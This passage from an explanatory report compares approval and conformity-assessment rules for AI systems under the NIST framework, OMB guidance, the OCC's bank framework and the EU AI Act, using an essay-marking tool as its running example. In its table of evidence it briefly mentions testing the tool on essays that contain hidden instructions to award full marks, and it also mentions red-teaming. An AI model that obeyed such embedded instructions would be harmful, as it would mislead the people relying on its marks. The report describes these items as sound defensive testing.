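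For the most novel systems, nobody may have worked out how much risk is tolerable, and NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in such cases. These may also be the cases where an outsider would most want strict approval requirements before deployment.

NIST says little more about who decides. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of development and deployment, and under Govern 2.1 the organisation documents who does what. This could mean that the chief executive approves every release or answers for decisions that product managers make. A company of five people may have nobody independent to ask, which is a fair reason not to require the same arrangement everywhere.

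The argument from context seems weaker here than for thresholds. A recommendation that the decision-maker's bonus should not depend on the launch date would make sense for both essay marking and medical diagnosis. NIST already recommends some independence for assessors, and could have recommended it for the decision-maker too without choosing any numbers.

### What the generative AI profile adds

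In July 2024 NIST published NIST AI 600-1, a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). A profile, as NIST defines it, applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a specific setting, application or technology.

The profile describes approval before deployment in more detail than the framework does. It recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria, and review them as part of the process for approving deployment. It also recommends a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Before developing highly capable models, organisations should plan how to test whether the models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

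NIST also cautions in the profile that existing tests before deployment may be inadequate or may not resemble the conditions of real use. For example, a model's score on a professional licensing exam does not establish that it is reliable in that profession. Examiners could assume that a candidate who knows the law also has ordinary human abilities, such as noticing when two pages of a contract are missing, but a model may lack those abilities. The profile therefore also recommends other evidence, including user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour.

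The organisation still sets the threshold values. But if it follows the profile, it will have written them down and linked them to a decision about release. Readers of the framework alone have to work out that link themselves.

### A framework under revision

NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028 but started early. According to a notice on the website of its AI resource centre, NIST is revising version 1.0, though the notice gives no date for the new version. NIST will update the Playbook after that. It changes the first digit of the version number only for major revisions, so a minor update would be version 1.1.

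The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. That would affect Govern 3, on workforce diversity, more obviously than Manage 1.1 or the evidence behind it. NIST now lists the framework on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified in September 2026), whose title is a term that US agencies have begun to use for AI in general.

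### Federal agencies have to test high-impact AI before using it

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This would normally include a tool that decides who receives a disability benefit, but not one that sorts an office's incoming post.

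Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and must prepare plans to reduce the risks. Agencies often buy AI from companies that do not let them see the model or its training data. They must then test it in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the answers, or giving the company test data and obtaining the results.

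The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefits, data quality, potential effects on people, costs and arrangements for reassessment. The assessment includes the results of an independent review and a record that somebody has accepted the risk. Several of these items resemble NIST's recommendations, but the duty comes from the memorandum, so an agency could not fulfil it just by declaring that it follows the NIST framework.

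OMB gave agencies a year to make their high-impact systems comply. An agency must safely stop using any system that it cannot bring into compliance, a consequence that NIST's recommendations do not carry. There are two main exceptions. Small pilot projects can be exempt if they meet certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. To waive a practice, the officer must determine in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

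Each waiver covers a specific system and is based on an assessment of its risks, so an officer cannot exempt the whole agency at once. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers and report them to OMB. But the memorandum makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI use in the agency, which may incline them to see a delay as an unacceptable obstacle.

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses each year, which give outsiders some idea of what the agencies treat as high-impact. To judge whether an agency tested a system properly before deployment, an outsider would also need the test results and the impact assessment.

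### Banks have a framework for examiners but no new duty

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing an executive order from autumn 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term is therefore not limited to machines cleverer than people, and would include a bank's customer service chatbot.

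The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The main idea is that controls could become stricter where failure or misuse could have more serious consequences. Such uses may warrant tighter limits on what the system can do by itself, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better arrangements for recovery.

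The technology's sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could present a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank that reserved its toughest review for its most advanced models could therefore review riskier systems too lightly.

Several of the components concern the period before deployment, and *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises them. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when it changes materially, considering whether the system's decisions are reversible, how they affect customers and how much the system does without a person. It may document what the system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend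 it. Governance may include a complete inventory and "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates".

That phrase describes an approval gate almost exactly, and more directly than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. An approval gate differs from the "human-in-the-loop" control in the same document, under which a person reviews an individual output or action before it takes effect. If a bank employee approves each payment that an AI agent proposes, someone still has to decide whether the agent should be proposing payments at all.

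*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Banks will probably still read it closely because it gives insight into what examiners may consider, as Morrison Foerster note.

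The OCC presents the framework as a supplement to banks' existing practices in areas such as model risk management, which is the checking and control of the mathematical models that banks use. It does not present it as a version of NIST's framework. (The two agencies' work does meet in cybersecurity. As Newsroom America's *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026) reports, the OCC aligns its examination programme there with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, but that is a separate document.)

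NIST drew on bank regulators' guidance on model risk management. The NIST Playbook's references for Manage 1.1 include the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and the OCC's handbook on the same subject. The Playbook still cites SR 11-7, although the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced it in April 2026.

The OCC left a gap in the new guidance by excluding generative AI and AI agents because they are novel and evolving rapidly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complained that bankers would have to sort out many of the problems with AI agents themselves. The November framework mainly covers these excluded systems, while the April guidance still applies to more conventional ones, such as a statistical model that scores loan applications. This narrows the gap for examiners, but banks still have no binding rule on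 how to approve an AI agent.

The OCC can still act if a bank's use of AI is unsafe or illegal, since its general requirements apply whatever technology the bank uses. It is less likely to act on missing paperwork alone. Under a rule it issued with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in August 2026, examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). An examiner might therefore say little about a bank that skipped its own approval gate for an AI agent, unless the agent broke the law or threatened to cause the bank a substantial financial loss.

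## Which systems need EU conformity assessment, and who carries it out?

The AI Act requires conformity assessment for two classes of AI system: safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Providers nearly always assess their own Annex III systems. A notified body is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products whose sector's law requires one. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

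### Safety components of regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Second, those laws must require a third party independent of the manufacturer to assess the product before sale. The rule applies whether the provider sells the AI system inside the product or separately.

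The 2026 amendments clarified what a safety component is. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

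Suppose a lift has two AI systems. One detects people standing between the closing doors, and the other decides which car to send to which floor. The door system is a safety component because of its purpose. The dispatching system is one only if a fault in it could endanger people, for example by moving a car while somebody is stepping in. The provider determines a system's intended purpose, but a system whose failure would endanger people is a safety component whatever that purpose is.

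According to the recitals to the amending regulation, the old definition was too unclear and could classify systems as high-risk when their risks did not justify it. A related amendment excludes products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Machinery now follows its own law

Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the sector's law. For those in Section B, such as aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the sector's law has to incorporate the Act's requirements instead.

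The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

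A factory robot that uses AI to stop its arm when a worker comes close will therefore go through the procedure in machinery law. It is still a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1), but the AI Act's conformity assessment does not apply to it. How strict the check will be depends largely on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation.

Some AI Act requirements could also be limited for Section A products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the sector's law already protects people at least as well as one of these requirements does, so that limiting it would not lower the overall level of protection.

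### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses in each area. The essay-marking tool is on the list because it evaluates what pupils have learned, but software that draws up a school timetable is not high-risk merely because a school uses it.

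The Commission can add or modify uses within these eight areas if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Under Article 7, it must consider how far the system acts by itself, whether a person can override it, what harm it has already done and how much people depend on its output. The Commission cannot use this power to add a ninth area.

### The exemption that a provider decides for itself

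Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions. The examples in the table are software a school might use alongside or instead of the essay tool.

| Description in Article 6(3) | Possible example |
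|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts scanned essays by class and date |
| Improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishes the wording of comments that a teacher has written |
| Detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Alerts a teacher who has marked today's essays more harshly than usual |
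| Performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Turns handwriting into typed text before the teacher marks it |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance at work. A tool that uses pupils' records to predict which of them will drop out would therefore stay high-risk, even if a teacher made every decision.

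The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and no authority has to agree first. The provider must document its assessment before release, register the system in a public EU database and give the documentation to the national authorities if they ask. The decision can require some judgement, since even a seemingly harmless program that converts handwriting to text could lower some pupils' marks if it misreads their spelling.

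The 2026 regulation shortened the database entry. The provider must still state which of the four descriptions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where the system is available. The European Union calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and describes the shorter entry as more proportionate. However, parents or journalists who look up a system can now see that the provider claimed an exemption but not its reasoning, which only an authority can demand.

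The provider has an interest in claiming the exemption, because an exempt system needs no conformity assessment. Deciding whether the exemption applies is therefore itself an approval step, and only the provider has to approve.

### When the rules start to apply

The amendments postponed the start date of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

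According to the recitals, the European Union postponed the original date mainly because the standards, common specifications and guidance meant to help providers comply were late, and because national authorities were set up late. Keeping the date would have raised costs in a way that the legislature considered unjustified.

According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the harmonised standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still under development. Member states had to designate the authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some had still not formally done so a week before that date.

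### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The relevant date is when the provider lawfully released the first unit of a particular type and model. If the essay company sold one copy to a private school in November 2027, it could keep selling that version to other private schools for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stayed the same. A version intended for state schools would have to comply by August 2030 if those schools count as public authorities.

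This exemption avoids withdrawing thousands of systems at once, but it also gives companies a reason to release a system early and then leave its design alone. If the essay company discovered that its tool marked recent learners of the language too harshly, a redesign to fix this could bring the whole system under the Act. Most software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long.

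### The assessment route for each class of system

Article 43 determines who assesses each kind of system and how. The table is based on the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as essay marking, hiring or credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
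| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Any other biometric system | Annex VII | A notified body or, for certain public users, an authority |
| Product in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The sector's procedure, including the AI Act's requirements | A notified body, or the manufacturer where the sector's law allows it and the manufacturer has applied the necessary standards |
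| Product in Section B of Annex I, including machinery | The sector's law alone | Whoever that law specifies |

If a system belongs to both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the sector's procedure.

A provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for remote identification, categorising people and emotion recognition, may use internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The provider must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied an available common specification. When the Official Journal lists a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

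The quality management standard of October 2026 would not be enough for providers to use internal control, because it covers the provider's organisation, while Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements that the system itself must meet. If no other standards become available by December 2027, all providers of new biometric systems will need a notified body. Once the standards are complete, all of these providers could assess their own systems.

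### Why a regulated product may not need a notified body

An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. Recital 20 of the 2026 regulation explains why not every such product goes to a notified body.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards in full, and otherwise require it to use a notified body. The European Union wanted to keep this option for products that contain AI, but a manufacturer can use it only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

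Under EU toy safety law, roughly speaking, a company that makes a talking doll with an AI safety component could assess it without a notified body if it followed both the toy standards and a full set of AI standards. While the AI standards are incomplete, the company would need a notified body even if the doll met every toy standard. A notified body remains compulsory where a sector's law offers no such choice, as for many medical devices.

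### When a public authority or the Commission is responsible

A provider that needs Annex VII can normally choose any notified body. But if the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market, takes the notified body's place. For EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This rule applies only to the Annex VII procedure, so once full standards exist, a company could assess its own face recognition system and sell it to the police.

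A market surveillance authority can also authorise a high-risk system for a limited time before its conformity assessment is complete. Article 46 allows this for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and only if the authority concludes that the system meets the requirements.

The 2026 regulation made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some third-party assessments. These are for systems built on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, if the same company or group developed both, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Some systems based on a company's own model are excluded from the AI Office's responsibility, including those in Annex I products and critical infrastructure. In practice, its role will therefore mainly concern biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition service that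 a company builds on its own model.

The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than leave it to the AI Office. The provider pays for the testing, and the Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a notified body that performs badly. Because the AI Office supervises these systems after release, it may later have to investigate a system that was approved in the Commission's name.

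### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI is only a few sentences long and has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it develops and checks its products, complies with Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the legal requirements.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for monitoring the system after release, are consistent with that documentation.

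If the system passes the assessment, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity. The declaration states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility, and gives the name and function of the person who signed it.

At the essay company, the head of compliance might spend a week comparing test reports with the legal requirements and then sign. Annex VI would also allow the head of development to do this, because it does not require the assessor to be independent of the people who built the system. Nor does it require the assessor to repeat any tests or send the results to anyone for approval.

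Annex VI also has no procedure for refusing approval. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply may not declare conformity, so it must fix the system or cancel the release. But it doesn't have to report the problem to anyone outside, and if it misses the problem, no one else is required to check for it before the release.

The result has no expiry date and lasts until a substantial modification.

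### Assessment by a notified body, step by step

Annex VII involves two applications, one for the provider's quality management system and one for the AI system itself.

1. The provider applies to a notified body with a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers and the technical documentation for each. It declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
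2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system complies with Article 17 and gives its reasons. The provider must report any changes that it later wants to make.
3. The provider applies for an assessment of the particular AI system's technical documentation.
4. The notified body examines the documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its work.
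5. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
6. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the model, including its parameters, the internal values that the model learned in training.
7. It issues a certificate, which may carry conditions, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.

Notified bodies can get access to data more easily than to models. A notified body can examine a model directly only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity, and it must justify its request. The law on trade secrets and intellectual property also applies. These limits protect the provider's most valuable asset, but a notified body may find it hard to show that it has exhausted the alternatives. For most questions, it will probably rely on documents, data and the system's outputs on test inputs.

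Only parts of Annex VII apply to regulated products in Section A, including the assessment of the quality management system, the rules on access to data and models, and later audits. The sector's own procedure governs the rest of the assessment.

Small and mid-sized companies may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Notified bodies must also avoid unnecessary burdens on providers and consider their size, without lowering the level of protection. Annex VII sets no deadline for the notified body's decision.

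### Refusal, appeal and the life of a certificate

If a notified body refuses to issue a required certificate, the provider cannot lawfully release the system. If the refusal is because of the training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework attaches anything nearly as specific to a refusal.

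The provider can appeal, because Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. The article does not specify who hears the appeal or how long it may take.

A provider could also apply to another notified body, since Annex VII forbids simultaneous applications but not successive ones. However, a notified body must report each refusal to the authority that oversees it and to the other notified bodies, so the next one should know about the earlier refusal.

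Certificates last up to five years for systems under Annex I and up to four years for those under Annex III. The notified body can extend a certificate after reassessing the system, each time by up to the same period. It audits the provider periodically, and may also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems or retest a certified system. The provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

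If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. A biometric provider that chose internal control would have no such certificate and no regular visits from an assessor.

### How an assessor becomes a notified body

An assessor applies to the notifying authority in its country, usually with an accreditation certificate. It must be independent of the providers whose systems it assesses and of their competitors, and may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It also needs enough in-house staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data.

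If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no accreditation certificate. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only bodies that have gone through this process may carry out conformity assessments as notified bodies under the Act.

Each notification specifies what the body may assess. A new Annex XIV has codes for product laws, for types of biometric system and for technologies, such as generative AI or systems that process images. It also has a code for emerging technologies, including AI agents. An assessor with long experience of X-ray software would therefore not automatically be allowed to assess a medical chatbot.

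The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and what they may assess. That list, rather than certifiers' own announcements, is the authoritative count of designated bodies. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body to assess biometric systems. The testing company DEKRA has accreditation from the same body and, in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, calls itself the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Accreditation is separate from designation, so neither announcement shows that any member state has designated a notified body under the Act.

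Two of the 2026 amendments should help increase capacity. The first lets assessors seek designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law through a single application and assessment, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. The second lets an assessor already designated under several product laws apply only once under the AI Act.

The other lets existing notified bodies for Section A products assess the AI in those products before they have a designation under the AI Act. Their original designation must have included a check of their independence, competence and staff. Recital 18 describes this as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Article 43(3) instead requires these bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 and does not state that the power ends then.

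The difference matters because the rules for regulated products apply only from August 2028. If the power ends after 18 months, it covers only early assessments, and a body still waiting for its designation could not carry out assessments when demand begins. If a timely application is enough, the body could continue assessing while it waits. The second reading fits the wording of the article better, and a recital cannot override an article. Even so, a manufacturer planning a release for autumn 2028 would be wise to ask its notified body whether it has applied for designation.

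Under the temporary arrangement, assessors of similar AI may also have met different requirements. The check for existing bodies covers four of the twelve paragraphs that apply to notified bodies under the AI Act, and leaves out the one on cybersecurity, for example. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examine how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessors, and identify what they call regulatory blind spots.

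### Is self-assessment a real approval gate?

Internal control has most of the parts of an approval gate. The planned release triggers it, the technical documentation is the evidence, the law sets the criteria and the provider signs a declaration. The main objection is that the company that wants to sell the system also decides whether it passes. Even ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves an outside auditor, although that auditor assesses only the organisation's processes.

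The legislature limited third-party assessment, at least in an initial phase, to regulated products and biometrics. According to recital 125 of the original Act, it did so because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety, and the Annex III uses posed different kinds of risk.

The point about experience is reasonable. An engineer who can judge whether a lift will stop safely may not be able to judge whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly. A poor outside assessment could also be worse than none if it gave customers false confidence. But many risks of biometric systems concern discrimination and privacy rather than physical safety, and the Act provides for notified bodies to assess those systems.

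The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument. The legislature cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks even though only a minority of systems need a notified body. If every hiring, credit and education tool had also needed a notified body, providers might have faced long queues, or assessors might have rushed their work.

Internal control also has legal force that a company's own release policy lacks. The law sets the requirements, and the authorities can fine a provider for breaching its obligations. However, the provider assesses its own system, with no independent decision before release. The authorities may check the assessment later, but that may be too late to undo the harm. For example, a pupil who lost a university place because of an unfair mark may not get it back.

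The role of standards makes this harder to defend. A biometric provider may assess itself only if it has detailed technical standards to follow. The essay company must use internal control even if no such standards exist, so it may have to interpret broadly worded legal requirements by itself, with no one checking whether its interpretation is too lenient. It could hire an outside expert, but Article 43 does not let it use the notified body procedure.

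The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend all or part of Annex VII to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could delay such a change for a long time. Notified bodies have little reason to hire experts in essay marking while no provider is required to use a notified body, so they may not do so until the Commission announces that the experts will be needed.

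## What must a provider show before the CE marking?

A provider must show that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act before it affixes the CE marking. The provider also needs a quality management system and a technical file containing the evidence. The Act sets no error rates or other numerical limits for these systems, so the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and tests the system against thresholds it chose in advance.

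### The requirements and the evidence for them

The table summarises Articles 9 to 15 as they stand in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. The Act rarely specifies what counts as sufficient evidence, so the right-hand column gives examples of what the essay company might offer.

| Article | What the provider must show | Possible evidence for the essay tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | It has identified and reduced the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the remaining risk is acceptable | A list of hazards, with the measures against each and the risk that remains |
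| 10, data governance | Its data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | A record of where the essays came from, who marked them and how many are by recent learners of the language |
| 11, technical documentation | An up-to-date file demonstrates that the system complies | The file for the version on sale |
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events that help people trace faults and monitor its use | A sample log with the software version, the mark and any correction by a teacher |
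| 13, information for deployers | The instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight | A guide for schools that gives the average error for each group of pupils |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it | A trial in which teachers looked for marks that the company had deliberately made wrong |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system is accurate enough for its purpose and withstands faults and attacks | Results on untidy homework, and on essays with hidden instructions to award full marks |

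An authority can quickly check whether a system keeps logs, but must use judgement to decide whether data are "sufficiently representative" or accuracy is "appropriate". Under Article 42, if the provider trained and tested the system on data from the setting where schools will use it, the law presumes that the data suit that setting. The provider would still have to look for bias in the data.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as pupils' ethnic origin or disabilities. The Act lets providers use it for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the information and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

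Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, so the provider needs evidence that oversight works in practice. The article mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A button for changing marks is weak evidence of effective oversight if teachers approve nearly everything the tool suggests. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

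Some providers can reuse cybersecurity evidence prepared under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. A system that meets that law's essential requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under that law covers them. It must still meet the requirements on accuracy and robustness. This rule comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union's 2026 regulation repeats it.

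### Reducing the risk and judging what remains

Under Article 9, risk management is a continuous process. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, estimates them for that use and for foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. After release, it also evaluates risks found through monitoring. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters for a tool that marks schoolwork.

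The provider first removes or reduces risks through the design, "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, if necessary, training. The essay company should therefore try to correct the tool's unfair marking before it relies on teachers to re-mark essays, and it should not substitute a warning in the manual for either step. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

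Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The wording leaves open who judges. The provider must judge first because it is responsible for compliance. If the system needs a notified body, that body may disagree, and a market surveillance authority may disagree after release.

The overall judgement matters because several small risks can affect the same person. Suppose the essay tool gives 0.3 marks too few to each of three groups: recent learners of the language, pupils with untidy handwriting and pupils who write unusually short essays. The company may accept each error because it is under the limit of half a mark. But if the errors add up, a pupil in all three groups loses 0.9 marks.

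### What scholars say about acceptable risk

An early version of Article 9 required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this criterion unworkable, especially on a narrow reading. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made the value judgements involved more explicit.

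The final text only partly answers their criticism. The word "reasonably" now limits which risks the provider must address, but the design must still reduce those risks as far as technically feasible. Read literally, this could require the essay company to keep collecting essays as long as each new batch makes the tool slightly fairer. A more practical reading would let it stop when further improvement is tiny and very expensive. Article 9(4) partly supports this reading, because it refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures.

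Even a reasonable provider needs some idea of what level of risk is acceptable. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft Act, uses a definition based on what people accept in a given context according to society's current values. For the AI Act, those values would include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must therefore consider more than its own appetite for risk, but the definition gives it no way to measure society's values.

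*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that setting thresholds for acceptable interference with fundamental rights is a normative and political decision, and that some residual effects are intolerable, for instance if they push people below a minimum level of dignity. On this view, a company could not justify such an effect by showing that it is rare or that the system benefits many others.

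The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examined how a provider might calculate it. They found that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines gave a specific method, and that each part of the definition allows several interpretations.

Probability depends on which event the provider counts. Suppose the essay tool makes a serious error in one essay out of 10,000, so the probability for a single essay is 0.01 per cent. If schools use the tool for 100,000 essays a year and the errors are independent, the expected number of serious errors in a year is ten, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. Both probabilities are correct, but a provider that wants the risk to look small will prefer the first.

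Severity is harder to measure because harms to different rights have no common unit. Money is a poor measure of lost freedom of expression, and Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with the right instead. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on harms to rights. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court awarded someone €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their personal data to another country.

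The two parts can also be combined in different ways. The usual method multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ (probability of harm × severity of harm)

Suppose a company scores severity in points. A harm of 10 points with a probability of 10 per cent adds 1 point to the total, and so does a harm of 10,000 points with a probability of 0.01 per cent. The formula gives a common inconvenience and a rare disaster equal weight, although most people would probably worry more about the disaster.

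The same paper argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which considers how serious a harm is before how likely it is. It combines this with weighing the system's risks against its purpose and the costs of regulation. The argument mainly concerns how the Act sorts systems into risk levels, but Article 9 uses the same definition of risk. Considering severity first would at least prevent a provider from hiding a grave harm in an average. The essay company could not use it to decide whether a gap of half a mark is acceptable, because ranking harms does not determine which are tolerable.

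The paper also warns of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the method that gives the most convenient answer. For example, a provider could collect little data, observe no harm and conclude that the probability of harm is zero. The paper recommends estimating risk under several interpretations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call for detailed guidance or involvement from regulators, and for meaningful input from affected people. Both proposals seem sensible, but Article 9 requires neither, so the essay company may decide what is acceptable without consulting any pupils.

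### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9(8) requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the average gap between the tool's marks and a human examiner's. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but the term most naturally means a limit that allows for chance, such as 95 per cent confidence that the gap is below half a mark.

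A tool can meet a limit on the average gap but fail once sampling uncertainty is included. Suppose the company tests the tool on 400 essays by recent learners and finds an average gap of 0.42 marks, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This is below half a mark, but another sample of essays might give a higher figure. The standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is 1.2 ÷ √400, or 0.06. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 0.42 + 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.52 marks, so the tool fails because this is above half a mark.

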